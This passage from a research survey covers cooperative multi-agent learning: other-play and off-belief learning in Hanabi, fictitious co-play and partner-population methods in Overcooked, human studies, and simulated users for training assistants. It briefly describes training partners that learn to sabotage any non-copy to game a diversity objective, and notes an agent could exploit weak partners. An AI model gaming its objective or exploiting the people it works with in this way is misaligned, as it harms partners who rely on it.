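Other-play raised the cross-play score by nearly 13 points and barely lowered the score with the training partner. The auxiliary task, which has nothing to do with symmetry, raised the cross-play score by 15 points on its own, and combining the two worked best. Hu and colleagues suggest that the auxiliary task encourages agents to act on facts about their cards instead of private codes.

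Other-play doesn't remove every private code. Agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with agents from other training runs, but those with more complicated networks developed different strategies. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Reordering the colours can't disrupt this code, because the code is the same for every colour.

### Hanabi with people

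Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent, in random order and with no information about either. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, so that a lucky deck couldn't favour either agent.

Teams with the other-play agent averaged 15.75 points, compared with 9.15 for teams with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three (p = .004). Teams lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and in 85% with the self-play agent. Both averages count the points scored in those games, so they would be much lower under the published rules.

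Before it was tested with people, the self-play agent had not looked like a poor partner. It scored 23.99 with its own copy and 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the chance events in training. With people, it scored less than half its cross-play score. Selecting agents by cross-play would have ruled out the worst self-play methods but not this one.

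The other-play agent's result was also modest in absolute terms. An earlier hand-coded agent designed to play well with people had averaged about 15 points with them.

### Choosing among equally good solutions

Treutlein and colleagues show that other-play can have several best solutions that don't work together. Their example has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players gain a point if they pull the same lever and lose a point if they don't. After the first round, each player sees what the other did.

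Without labels, the players can only choose at random in the first round. If they match, both can repeat their choice in the second round, or both can switch to the other lever. If they don't match, they choose at random again, because this version of other-play also treats the two players as interchangeable and can't assign one to switch and the other to stay.

Either plan averages 0.5 points, since the random choices average zero and the players are sure to earn a point in the second round half the time. Other-play provides no basis for choosing between them. But if an agent that repeats meets one that switches, they lose a point in the second round whenever they matched in the first, so they average −0.5. In experiments, separate runs of other-play learned incompatible plans. Treutlein and colleagues suggest the same problem may explain why other-play agents without the auxiliary task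 scored over 8 points less in Hanabi cross-play than with their training partners.

Their remedy is a tie-breaking rule that ranks the best solutions in the same order for every developer, however they label the game. Each developer trains up to 32 policies, removes the labels from records of their play, and scores the records using a neural network with the same random settings for every developer. The developer then keeps the policy with the highest score. Treutlein and colleagues proved that an idealized version of this method is optimal for developers who share no labels. The practical version came close to the best possible score in two small games.

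They also consider the remedy unsatisfactory. A shared random network is itself an arbitrary convention, which other-play was supposed to avoid, and a person who meets the agent has no access to the network. A natural preference, such as repeating what has just worked, would be easier for a stranger to guess. Even that wouldn't help in another of their games, where every best solution arbitrarily picks one player to change levers after a mismatch. It would make more sense for both players to choose at random, but this scores lower on the other-play objective.

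Treutlein and colleagues propose letting developers agree on general ideas but not on code, random seeds or other details. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested how much such details matter for other-play in Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They programmed 22 variants with different features, such as network type and learning-rate schedule, and discarded the 11 that did poorly even with their training partners. Agents from the same variant averaged 4.89 points in cross-play, and agents from different variants averaged 4.85. Differences in code caused no measurable loss, at least when one team wrote all the variants, used the same underlying learning algorithm and tested them only with other agents.

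### Off-belief learning

Other-play still allows codes that treat all colours alike. Off-belief learning (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) goes further by having the agent interpret all past actions as if a fixed policy, π<sub>0</sub>, had chosen them. This removes a circular dependence in ordinary self-play, where a hint's meaning depends on when the partner gives it, which in turn depends on how the agent will respond. Because of this dependence, the two agents can settle on almost any meaning.

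In the simplest case, π<sub>0</sub> acts at random. If a partner points out a green card, the agent learns that the card is green and nothing else, since a random player would have had no reason for choosing that hint. The agent still expects sensible play from now on. It learns a policy

π<sub>1</sub>(*a*) ∝ exp[*Q*(*a*)/*T*],

where *Q*(*a*) is the expected reward of action *a* if π<sub>0</sub> chose all earlier actions and π<sub>1</sub> will choose all later ones. The temperature *T* controls how strongly the policy favours the best action.

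Hu and colleagues proved that, for a given π<sub>0</sub> and *T*, this process has only one solution in games where players take turns. The agent's beliefs about hidden cards no longer depend on the policy it is learning, so one can work backwards from the last turn and find a single answer at each step. That is impractical in Hanabi, where training relies on simulation instead:

1. A neural network learns to guess a player's hidden cards on the assumption that π<sub>0</sub> chose every earlier action.
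2. On each turn of a practice game, the program draws a possible hand from these guesses and simulates what would follow, with the partner using the current version of π<sub>1</sub>.
3. The agent updates its estimate of the action's value from the simulated result instead of the real one.

A small game shows the difference from self-play. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light bulb at no loss of points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Self-play agents use the bulb and earn 10 with their training partners, but in half of all pairings between separate runs they disagree about what the light means and lose 10. Off-belief agents remove the barrier and earn 5 with any partner trained in the same way.

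However, an agent that takes hints only literally wastes information, so Hu and colleagues repeat the process in levels. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had chosen them, so it can infer that a partner who hinted at a card probably had a useful fact to share. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way. The table shows average Hanabi scores, including scores with an imitation policy trained on games from a board-game site.

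| Agent | With a copy of itself | With agents from other runs | With the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level 1 agent scored nearly 21 points without any conventions. When it played a card, it knew both the colour and the rank more than 60% of the time. It scored lower than the other-play agent in cross-play but 5 points higher when paired with the imitation policy.

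Other-play scored highly in cross-play partly because its runs shared a convention. Training shuffled the colours, so the agents consistently learned to signal mainly by rank. They averaged 22.81 points with one of these rank-signalling agents, but only 4.05 with an agent that Hu and colleagues had nudged towards signalling by colour. Level 4 off-belief agents, which used colour and rank about equally, as people do, scored 14.46 with the rank-signalling partner and 21.78 with the colour-signalling one.

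Off-belief learning has a weakness when players act simultaneously. A one-step game has no past actions to reinterpret, so the method is identical to self-play and could settle on either side of the corridor. Developers can impose an artificial order, in which the second player assumes that the first followed π<sub>0</sub>, but this doesn't help in the lever game. If the first player pulls at random, the second player's expected reward is 0.1 for each of the nine better levers and 0.09 for the 0.9 lever, so the second player ignores the one lever that strangers could agree on. *Expected Return Symmetries* also reports that off-belief learning fails completely in this game.

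### How people rate these partners

A team score doesn't measure whether people would want to play with an agent again. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. The participants didn't know which agent was which.

The scores did not differ significantly (p = .71), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better, felt better understood by it and considered it the better player. Novices rated the two agents about equally, while the 19 more experienced players rated the other-play agent much lower. The three people who reached 24 points with the other-play agent all reported the strongest possible preference for SmartBot, although each had scored at least 20 points more in total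 with the other-play agent. One participant said of the other-play agent's response to hints, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

Siu and colleagues suggest that other-play prepares an agent for partners who have also trained to cooperate with strangers. But human Hanabi players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss their play afterwards. Experienced players expect their teammates to recognise familiar situations. SmartBot's rules include common human conventions.

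In a larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people each played with two of eight agents. Off-belief agents received some of the highest teamwork ratings, so people don't dislike learned partners in general. The other-play agent's ratings were low, but this time they were comparable to SmartBot's.

The other-play agent had also scored highest of the eight in games with a wide range of other programs. But agents' scores with other programs had no significant correlation with people's ratings (*r* = 0.05) when an agent that moved at random was excluded. Even the score that people achieved with an agent only weakly predicted their rating of it (*r* = 0.20).

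Obvious mistakes seem to matter beyond their effect on the score. Participants could press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the presses made after the agent played a card, the agent already had enough information to determine that the card was unplayable. Other-play agents made this mistake relatively often.

Neither study included a human partner for comparison, but *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) did. To help develop questionnaires about teamwork, the study had 94 people play two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent that had trained with the rule-based one.

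### Labels and conventions that people share

Other-play treats symmetrical options as interchangeable, but people often don't. Two friends who lose each other in New York might both head for the same landmark, although any place would do if both chose it. Game theorists call such an option a focal point. It stands out because of what people know about the world beyond the game's rules and payoffs. People also share social conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on. Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded all such cues when they defined zero-shot coordination.

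In the corridor where 70% of people step left, every policy earns the same reward during other-play training. The agent might therefore end up always stepping right and get past only 30% of people, whereas training on recordings of them would have taught it to step left.

Ignoring the names of the colours probably does little harm in Hanabi, because a convention such as hinting a card's colour only when the card is playable works equally well for red and blue. But many such conventions are possible, and competitive players have already chosen some of them. According to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), a community of players publishes a convention system and teaches it to newcomers.

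Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, tested whether players' choices give their partners information beyond the literal content of the hints. For each card played, they calculated the chance that the play would fail, given only the visible cards and that literal content. They then subtracted the actual failure rate. If the partner's choices carry no extra information, the difference should average zero. A gap shows that the choices carried some, but its size doesn't measure how much.

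In 425 games between people, plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than expected from the literal information alone. On the same turns, the card that looked safest from that information would have failed 15.6% of the time, while the cards people played failed 5.3% of the time. These games came from a site where the convention system is popular, so casual players may rely less on implied meaning.

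For off-belief agents, the gap rose from 1.6 points at the first level to 21.7 at the fifth. The higher-level agents' choices therefore conveyed more than their literal content, even though the agents learned without human data. This doesn't show that they use people's conventions, because any partner who tends to hint at playable cards produces a gap.

Fukushima and colleagues also analysed older games between people and three rule-based agents, two of which chose hints to convey an intention. People took similar risks with all three, playing cards that had a 38% to 41% chance of failing based on literal information alone. Their plays failed as little as 14.4% of the time with an agent that conveyed intentions, but 34.4% of the time with the agent that did not. People apparently inferred intentions from hints whether or not the agent had chosen them to convey one, so an agent that avoids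 conventions can still mislead a partner who expects them.

Dizdarević and colleagues tested other-play with their two-player human proxies, trained on games that follow the published conventions. The agent averaged 13.9 points, more than ordinary self-play but well below the 21.0 for off-belief learning. Its median was 19, much higher than its average, which suggests that it usually coordinated quite well but sometimes failed completely.

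Training on human data can work better than off-belief learning if there is enough data. A best response to an imitation policy trained on the full collection of two-player games averaged 22.6 points with the proxies, about 3 more than an agent that used only the small public set. The proxies were also built from the full collection, so the comparison probably overstates the advantage the agent would have with people.

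## Fictitious co-play and varied partner populations

Other-play trains an agent to avoid conventions that a stranger would have to guess. Fictitious co-play trains it with partners who follow different conventions, so that it learns to notice what a partner is doing and adjust. Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind developed the method using a version of Overcooked. Fictitious co-play needs no human data, and much of the later work on partner populations builds on it.

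### How fictitious co-play works

The method has four steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random seed. The runs don't affect one another, so they can settle on different conventions.
2. Keep three versions of each agent: the untrained network, the version that earned about half the final reward, and the finished agent. This gives 96 partners, ranging from beginners to experts.
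3. Freeze all 96 so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new agent by reinforcement learning, drawing its partner at random from the 96 in each game.

The new agent's policy π maximizes

(1/96) Σ *J*(π, π<sub>*k*</sub>),

where the sum runs over all the partners π<sub>*k*</sub>, and *J* is again the average total reward when two policies play together. The result is a best response to the population as a whole. If the partners kept learning, they could adjust to the agent's habits, as a copy does in self-play. Because they are frozen, the agent has to do all the adapting.

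Saving partly trained versions of each agent requires no extra training, since every run already produces them. The idea comes from fictitious self-play, a method for competitive games in which agents train against past versions of their opponents. The past versions stop agents in those games from cycling through the same few strategies, while in Overcooked they represent less skilled partners.

### Why the agent needs a memory

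An agent that treats every partner alike can only find a compromise between them. In the corridor, suppose a third of the partners always step left, a third always step right, and a third are beginners who step either way at random. Whichever side the agent chooses, it gets past half of them on average.

If the agent meets the same partner several times in a row, it can do better by remembering what the partner did. A partner who stepped left in the first meeting is twice as likely to be one who always steps left as to be a beginner. If the agent steps left in the second meeting, it therefore succeeds with probability 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2), or 5/6. If the partner steps left again, stepping left in the third meeting succeeds with probability 9/10.

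More generally, after the partner has taken actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>*n*</sub> in situations *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub>, the probability that it is partner *k* is proportional to

*P*(*k*) × π<sub>*k*</sub>(*a*<sub>1</sub> | *s*<sub>1</sub>) × … × π<sub>*k*</sub>(*a*<sub>*n*</sub> | *s*<sub>*n*</sub>),

where *P*(*k*) is the chance of drawing that partner in the first place. The agent doesn't have to perform this calculation. Strouse and colleagues gave it an LSTM, a type of neural network that carries information from one timestep to the next, and reinforcement learning favours storing whatever helps the agent score later in the game.

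Memory is useful even when the agent can see the whole kitchen. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) point out in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* that the partner's policy is hidden and that a single timestep doesn't reveal it.

### The value of unskilled partners

Strouse and colleagues compared fictitious co-play with self-play, population play, and Carroll and colleagues' method of training with an imitation policy. In population play, 32 agents learn together in random pairings.

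The agents were first tested with artificial partners, including a human proxy, an imitation policy fitted to recordings that no agent had trained on. The fictitious co-play agent scored highest with every kind of partner. With the human proxy, it even outscored the agent that had trained with an imitation policy.

The researchers then changed the training population to find out which partners mattered. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game across five kitchens.

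| Test partner | All three versions | Finished versions only | All three versions, varied networks | Finished versions only, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Dropping the unfinished versions cut deliveries with the human proxy from 10.6 to 4.7. Varying the design of the partners' neural networks recovered some of the lost deliveries, but it added nothing when the unfinished versions were present.

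The number of seeds mattered less. When the agent trained with all three versions of each partner, it made 8.4 deliveries with the proxy for 4 seeds, 9.1 for 8, 10.6 for 32 and 10.8 for 128. Even the 12 partners of mixed skill from 4 seeds prepared the agent much better than 32 experts did.

Unskilled partners probably help because they stand still, block the way or leave a job half done, creating situations that experts avoid. Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents also improved when they practised from a wider range of situations, so part of the benefit may come from that range rather than from learning other conventions. In the study with people, participants spent much of their time standing still, which a self-play agent seldom encounters in training.

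### The study with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person played 20 one-minute games in the five kitchens, with agents trained by every method, and earned 10 cents for each soup. After every two games, they said which of the two partners they preferred and how strongly.

Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent (p < .001 in each comparison). The test statistic was *t* = 7.8 against the agent trained with an imitation policy, 8.2 against the population-play agent and 12.3 against the self-play agent. Training without the partially trained partners made the agent perform worse with people as well (*t* = 14.4).

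Participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to each of the others, although its advantage over the agent trained with an imitation policy was only just significant (p = .047). In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, they sometimes preferred another agent. Preferences didn't always match the scores. People delivered about as many soups with the population-play agent as with the agent trained on human data, but they preferred the latter (p = .003).

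The agents' movements may explain why the scores differed. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, the fictitious co-play agent moved more often than the others, probably because it got stuck behind people less. One participant said that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me". In kitchens with two pots, the fictitious co-play agent used both almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

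The study is good evidence that an agent can learn to work with people without human data. It is weaker evidence that training with varied partners works better than training with human data, because the researchers recorded only five games per kitchen, fewer than Carroll and colleagues had, and used half of that data to build the training partner.

### Training a population together

Population play doesn't guarantee variety, even with many agents. Each agent in a common-payoff game gains by matching the others, so if 20 of 32 walkers in a corridor step right, the other 12 will earn more by switching. The whole population can end up with one convention, just as a single self-play run does.

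Hu and colleagues reported failed attempts at population training in Hanabi in their paper on other-play. A hint code shared by a whole population would be as unfamiliar to a new partner as one shared by two copies of the same agent.

Strouse and colleagues found that population play did significantly better than self-play in Overcooked. They suggest that Carroll and colleagues saw no such benefit because their population of three agents was too small to stay varied.

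Training agents separately doesn't guarantee variety. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a game where two agents score by meeting at the same one of four equally good landmarks. Five populations of four self-play agents covered 2.8 of the landmarks on average. This could be chance rather than the collapse the paper describes, because four agents choosing independently and at random would cover 2.7 on average. With 32 such agents, the population would almost certainly cover all four.

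The Overcooked result points to a problem that extra seeds may not solve. All 20 self-play agents spent most of their time fetching onions and loading them into pots, and almost none of it serving soup. Agents trained with these partners never learned to load onions themselves, so they scored nothing with a scripted partner that only fetched dishes and served. Fictitious co-play had the same problem, because the partly trained versions of the self-play agents mostly did the same job less well. However, these self-play agents had barely learned the game, so they are a poor guide to what well-trained populations would contain.

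### Variety in actions and preferences

Fictitious co-play gets partners of different skill levels by using versions saved during training, but it relies on random seeds to produce different conventions. Later methods encourage partners to differ in particular ways.

Maximum-entropy population-based training, or MEP, rewards partners for acting differently from one another. As Teiletche and colleagues describe it, the partners train at the same time, each with a copy of itself, and receive a bonus on top of the task reward. The bonus is proportional to the entropy of π̄, the average of all their policies. Entropy measures how unpredictable an action is:

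*H*(π) = −Σ π(*a*) log π(*a*).

The entropy of the average policy has two parts:

*H*(π̄) = average of *H*(π<sub>*k*</sub>) + JSD(π<sub>1</sub>, …, π<sub>*K*</sub>).

The first part is the randomness within each partner. The second part, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the *K* partners disagree. Suppose a corridor population has one partner who always steps left and one who always steps right. Their average policy is 50/50, and its entropy of 0.69 comes entirely from disagreement. Two partners who each toss a coin have the same average policy and earn the same bonus, but they don't disagree. The task reward favours the partners who always choose the same side, because they always get past their own copies, while the coin-tossers do so only half the time.

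When training the final agent, MEP more often samples the partners that the agent does worst with. In the version that Teiletche and colleagues use, an agent with four partners plays 40% of its games with the hardest partner and 10% with the easiest.

A population can have high entropy even if all its agents use the same strategy. For example, two chefs may take different routes around the kitchen while both only carry onions.

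Another approach gives partners different preferences. Most self-play partners maximize only the task reward, but people may avoid a job they dislike or stick to a familiar routine even if the team loses points. Ahmad and colleagues describe hidden-utility self-play, which models such biases as reward functions that the agent can't see. In the corridor, a partner might receive 1 point for getting past and an extra 0.3 for stepping left. It would step left unless it expected the agent to step right more than 65% of the time. Ordinary self-play would not produce this partner, because the task reward is the same for both sides. The biases are hard to choose, since developers can include only those they think of or know how to generate.

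### Partners that sabotage the game to look different

Researchers can also look for strategies that don't work together. If a new partner does well with its own copy but badly with every existing partner, it has probably learned something new. But an easier way to get the same scores is to recognize a copy and obstruct everyone else. For example, a chef could start each game by turning left twice and check whether its partner does the same. It would cook normally with a copy, but with anyone else it would stand in front of the pot until the game ended. Its scores would make it look incompatible with the others even if it cooked in exactly the same way, and an agent that trained with it would mostly learn to cope with being blocked.

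Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, note that partners can learn this kind of sabotage under LIPO, an earlier method that minimizes cross-play scores within the population. CoMeDi, short for "Cross-play Optimized, Mixed-play Enforced Diversity", is one attempt to prevent it. It adds partners to the population one at a time. For each new partner π, it finds the existing partner π<sub>*j*</sub> that π does best with, and trains π to maximize

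*J*(π, π) − 0.25 *J*(π, π<sub>*j*</sub>) + *J*<sub>mixed</sub>(π, π<sub>*j*</sub>).

The first term rewards the new partner for playing well with a copy of itself, and the second penalizes it for playing well with π<sub>*j*</sub>. The third term, called mixed play, discourages sabotage. The game starts with π and π<sub>*j*</sub>. At a random moment, a copy of π replaces π<sub>*j*</sub>, and only the reward earned after that counts. If π is a saboteur, both copies act as if they are still playing with a stranger, so they block the pot and earn nothing. A partner can do well in mixed play only if it cooperates in situations that a stranger helped create.

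This safeguard can also exclude real strategies. Liang and colleagues built a kitchen called Multi-strategy Counter, where players can make onion or tomato soup but can ruin a dish by adding the wrong ingredient. The CoMeDi population for this kitchen never used tomatoes. They explain that an onion cook and a tomato cook can together reach a state from which they can't recover, so the algorithm avoids keeping both in the population. A partner that started using tomatoes would score badly in mixed play if the pot already held a mixture, even if it hadn't sabotaged anything.

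### Does more variety produce a better agent?

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the Cross Environment Co-Play method, measured the variety of four populations of eight partners by calculating the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the partners' actions in the same situations, averaged over five Overcooked kitchens. They also looked for the two most similar partners in any one kitchen.

| Population | Average divergence | Divergence between the two most similar partners |
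|---|---|---|
| Cross Environment Co-Play | 0.299 | 0.089 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0.309 | 0.067 |
| MEP | 0.336 | 0.005 |
| CoMeDi | 0.429 | 0.079 |

A high average can hide near-duplicates. In Forced Coordination, two of the MEP partners behaved almost identically, although MEP had the second-highest average overall.

People scored highest with the Cross Environment Co-Play agent, which had the least varied partners, measured by average divergence. That agent had also trained in many different kitchens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partner variety. In both kitchens of Liang and colleagues' study with people, an agent trained with MEP partners scored higher than one trained with CoMeDi partners.

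Differences in partners' actions are therefore an unreliable guide to how useful a population will be. Its usefulness depends on whether it includes partners who need the agent to respond in ways that people will also need, and researchers can't check that without some evidence about people.

### GAMMA: partners from a generative model

Even a large population contains a fixed set of partners. Liang and colleagues' method, GAMMA, trains a generative model on recorded games and uses it to produce new partners. The recordings can come from people or from an existing population, and the method works as follows:

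1. An encoder network reads a recorded game and summarizes how a player behaved in 16 numbers, written *z*.
2. A decoder network uses *z* and the game so far to predict the player's next action. The two networks train together, with a KL penalty that keeps the values of *z* close to a standard normal distribution.
3. For each practice game, the program draws a new *z* from that distribution, and the decoder plays as the corresponding partner.
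4. A new agent learns a best response to these partners by reinforcement learning.

If one region of values corresponds to chefs who carry onions and another to chefs who serve, values in between may produce chefs who do some of each. As evidence of this wider coverage, Liang and colleagues map the values in two dimensions and find that the generated partners spread out further than the original ones. Such a map can distort distances, so the results with people are better evidence.

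Developers who have a few human recordings can also steer the model towards human play. They encode the recordings, average the values of *z*, and sample new partners near that average. Liang and colleagues also used the recordings to adjust the decoder.

The GAMMA study tested nine agents with 80 people recruited through Prolific, in one-minute games on Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. The table shows average team scores for agents trained directly with each source of partners and for agents trained with a GAMMA model of the same source.

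| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, GAMMA | Multi-strategy Counter, direct | Multi-strategy Counter, GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human recordings | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |

GAMMA significantly improved six of the eight scores. The gain over MEP in Counter Circuit could easily be due to chance (p = .64). In Multi-strategy Counter, the agent scored lower when trained with a GAMMA model of the human recordings than with an ordinary imitation policy (p = .07).

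The CoMeDi row shows GAMMA's main weakness, which is that its generative model can blend the strategies in its data but is unlikely to produce one that depends on an ingredient no partner used. The CoMeDi partners never used tomatoes in Multi-strategy Counter, so the model didn't learn to use them either. With that population, GAMMA raised the score from 27.1 to only 34.7, compared with 88.3 when it learned from the MEP population.

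The best agent combined the MEP population with human recordings and scored 91.1 in Counter Circuit and 93.1 in Multi-strategy Counter. In the second kitchen, its lead over the agent trained with an ordinary imitation policy was not significant (p = .43), so 38 short recordings of people were nearly as useful there as a much more elaborate method.

These results reverse Strouse and colleagues' ranking of fictitious co-play and human data. In both kitchens, people scored at least twice as much with the agent trained on human recordings as with the fictitious co-play agent. Liang and colleagues used 8 seeds instead of 32, but using 8 lowered the score by only about 14% in Strouse and colleagues' tests with the human proxy. The kitchens, networks and amounts of human data also differed between the studies. Neither approach is clearly better in general, and the combined agent's results suggest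 using both when some recordings are available.

Participants' comments mostly matched the scores. One participant said the GAMMA agent trained on the fictitious co-play population started leaving onions on the counter after the participant had done so. Others complained that the ordinary fictitious co-play agent was inconsistent or got in the way. CoMeDi was an exception, with high ratings in Counter Circuit despite a middling score.

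### Steering a team towards better strategies

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, argue that training with more kinds of partner isn't enough. No population can include everything people might do, especially in larger teams. An agent trained as a best response to a very broad population may also become overly cautious, so that it copes with everyone but doesn't help any team work especially well.

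The method first trains a varied population and rewards agents for actions that make a teammate's next useful step more likely. Another network then learns to recognize which of these training teams a game in progress most resembles. The final agent gets an extra reward when a game starts to look more like those of the higher-scoring teams. It therefore learns both to follow its teammates and to lead them towards strategies that have worked before.

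Thirty people took part in the tests. Ten played one-on-one with an agent, and 20 played in pairs, with an agent as the third member of the team. Each person or pair tried the new agent, an MEP agent and a GAMMA agent in three kitchens.

With one person, the new agent scored significantly higher than both MEP and GAMMA in the Pipeline kitchen, where the team has to pass ingredients along a chain before earning anything. It scored 251.4, against 217.0 for MEP and 173.7 for GAMMA. With two people, it was significantly better than both in Forced Coordination, scoring 479.1 against 435.1 for MEP and 423.0 for GAMMA. It had no significant advantage in the other four combinations of kitchen and team size, but with only ten teams of each size, smaller differences could easily have gone undetected.

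### Varying the kitchen as well as the partner

Most agents in these studies trained in the same kitchens used to test them. Cross Environment Co-Play trains agents to work both with new partners and in new kitchens. Zhang and colleagues trained six self-play agents across many generated kitchens and kept an early, middle and late version of each. They then froze these versions and used them as partners to train a new agent in a similarly wide range of kitchens.

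Jha and colleagues had already tried to combine the two kinds of variety, without much success. Zhang and colleagues also trained the agent to predict what the kitchen would look like one timestep later. To do this well, it has to anticipate its partner's next move. Without the prediction task, the agent did clearly worse in cross-play.

In the study with 73 people, each person played in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The Cross Environment Co-Play agent scored higher than the other population-based agents, even though they had trained in that kitchen and it had not. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less.

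Zhang and colleagues then looked for signs that the agent was inferring its partner's skill. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from the agent's memory, whether an artificial partner was an early, middle or late version. The predictions were better than chance and improved as the game went on. The researchers saw no such improvement with an agent trained by self-play in varied kitchens.

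The agent also acted on this information. In one situation, it was holding an onion while the upper pot needed one more and the nearer pot needed two. With a skilled partner, it tended to use the nearer pot, apparently expecting the partner to add the last onion. With a beginner, it tended to complete the upper pot, which guaranteed at least one soup. When people played, the classifier's estimates loosely matched how much experience they reported. Judging a partner's skill helps both players in Overcooked, but in a mixed-motive game an agent could use this ability to find and exploit weak partners.

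### Partners written by a language model

With PopGen, Teiletche and colleagues look for variety in descriptions of behaviour instead of in actions. A language model reads about a game and proposes many kinds of player, such as a chef who specializes in loading onions. It then selects descriptions that are realistic, relevant and specific, and writes a short program for each. Another model checks whether the program's play matches the description. If it doesn't, the language model receives feedback and tries again.

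Teiletche and colleagues measured variety by converting the descriptions into numerical vectors and calculating the average distance between them. In Overcooked, variety stopped increasing after about four partners. With one or two partners, the final agent always failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, its worst score improved considerably.

The researchers tested the agents with four scripted partners in each of four games, without human players, and the PopGen agents had the highest average in every game. In Overcooked, they averaged 121 points, compared with 86 for CoMeDi, 63 for agents trained with finished self-play partners and 41 for fictitious co-play. The PopGen result varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 59, so its lead over CoMeDi is uncertain. With two scripted partners that only served soup, CoMeDi averaged 141 and 112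 points, while PopGen averaged 53 with each.

The test probably suits PopGen because each scripted chef sticks to one or two jobs, the kind of player that a short written description tends to produce. Real players change jobs, hesitate and learn during the game. Teiletche and colleagues say that a study with people is still necessary.

### Partners with human limits

Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, vary how quickly partners react and how well they see. Their game is a version of Lunar Lander in which one player controls a spacecraft's main engine and the other its side thrusters. The partners react to what happened 140 to 190 milliseconds earlier on average, need a short pause between actions, and don't notice small changes in speed or tilt. The researchers took these limits from studies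 of human perception and movement, and varied them slightly across 45 training partners. They decided against giving partners different rewards because that would build in the designer's assumptions about how people vary.

To see whether the partners behaved like people, Simmons and colleagues asked 20 people from their department and its circle of colleagues to play the game alone. They compared human and agent play on 22 features, such as how long players held each control. People differed from the constrained partners by 4.12 and from the unconstrained agents by 7.41, while two random halves of the human group differed by 1.19 on the same scale. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, the constrained partners 1.62 times and the unconstrained agents 6.12 times.

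The constrained partners only partly resembled people. They spent less time doing nothing than people did, and varied less in how long they fired the main engine. A realistic reaction time also doesn't give a partner human preferences or conventions.

No person has yet played alongside an agent trained with these partners. In cross-play, such agents averaged 251 points across four groups of artificial partners, compared with 252 for agents from a population that trained together and 244 for fictitious co-play. Only the agents trained with these partners scored higher with unfamiliar kinds of partner than with new partners of the kind they had trained with. But that kind was the hardest for every agent to work with, so any other group was easier.

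Simmons and colleagues plan a study in which 100 people will play with four types of agent, including one trained with fictitious co-play. They also plan to test whether the agents' ranking in cross-play predicts their ranking with people.

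## Simulated users for training language models

A language model assistant's partner is the user. Like developers of game-playing agents, developers who want to train an assistant on whole conversations don't have enough human partners, so they have another language model write the user's messages. This user simulator plays the same role as the self-play copy or imitation policy in Overcooked, and the assistant learns something close to a best response to it.

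### How the training works

Each practice conversation starts with a goal given only to the simulator, such as getting a letter shortened. The simulator writes the first message, the assistant replies, and they take turns until the simulator ends the conversation or they reach a limit. The conversation then receives a score, which reinforcement learning uses to update only the assistant.

Let *z* be the user's goal and *h* the conversation so far. The assistant's policy π(reply | *h*) is trained to maximize the average score over conversations in which a simulator with policy *u*(message | *z*, *h*) writes the user's messages. Changing *u* changes which situations the assistant encounters and which replies score well.

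Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which runs several conversations with the same goal and compares their scores. Everything the assistant wrote in conversation *i* receives the same credit,

*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*R*<sub>*i*</sub> − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

Four conversations that score 4, 6, 6 and 8 receive credits of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the replies in the last conversation more likely and those in the first less likely. This happens whether the last conversation scored 8 because its answers were better or because their wording happened to suit the simulator.

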